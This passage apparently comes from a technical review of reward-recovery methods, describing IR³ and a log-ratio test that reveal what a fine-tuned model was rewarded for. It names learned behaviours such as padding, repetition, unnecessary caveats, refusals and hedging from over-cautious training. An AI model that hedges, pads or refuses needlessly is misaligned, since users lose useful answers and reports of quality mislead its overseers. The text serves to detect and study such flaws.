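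*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out the trained model's response from among four of the original model's responses to the same prompt, rather than choosing pairs by toxicity. The network's scores then estimate the reward, apart from an offset that depends only on the prompt. In tests with Llama-2-7B and five known rewards, the rank correlation between the estimated and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89.

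They then split the network's internal activity into features that a language model could describe. These included repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats when training had favoured long answers, and refusals and hedging when it had made the model too cautious. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour to identify the features responsible, so a developer could use it to investigate vagueness only if they already suspected it.

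With access to both models, a developer can also calculate $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the quantity behind implicit reward models, for any response. Even when training stops short of the ideal policy, this number measures how much more or less likely the response has become. The developer can take several answers to the same social question and check whether the number rises with politeness, vagueness or correctness. The answers should be of similar length, because the number is a sum over words and tends to be further from zero for longer answers. If it rises with vagueness even among equally polite answers, the policy has learned to be vague.
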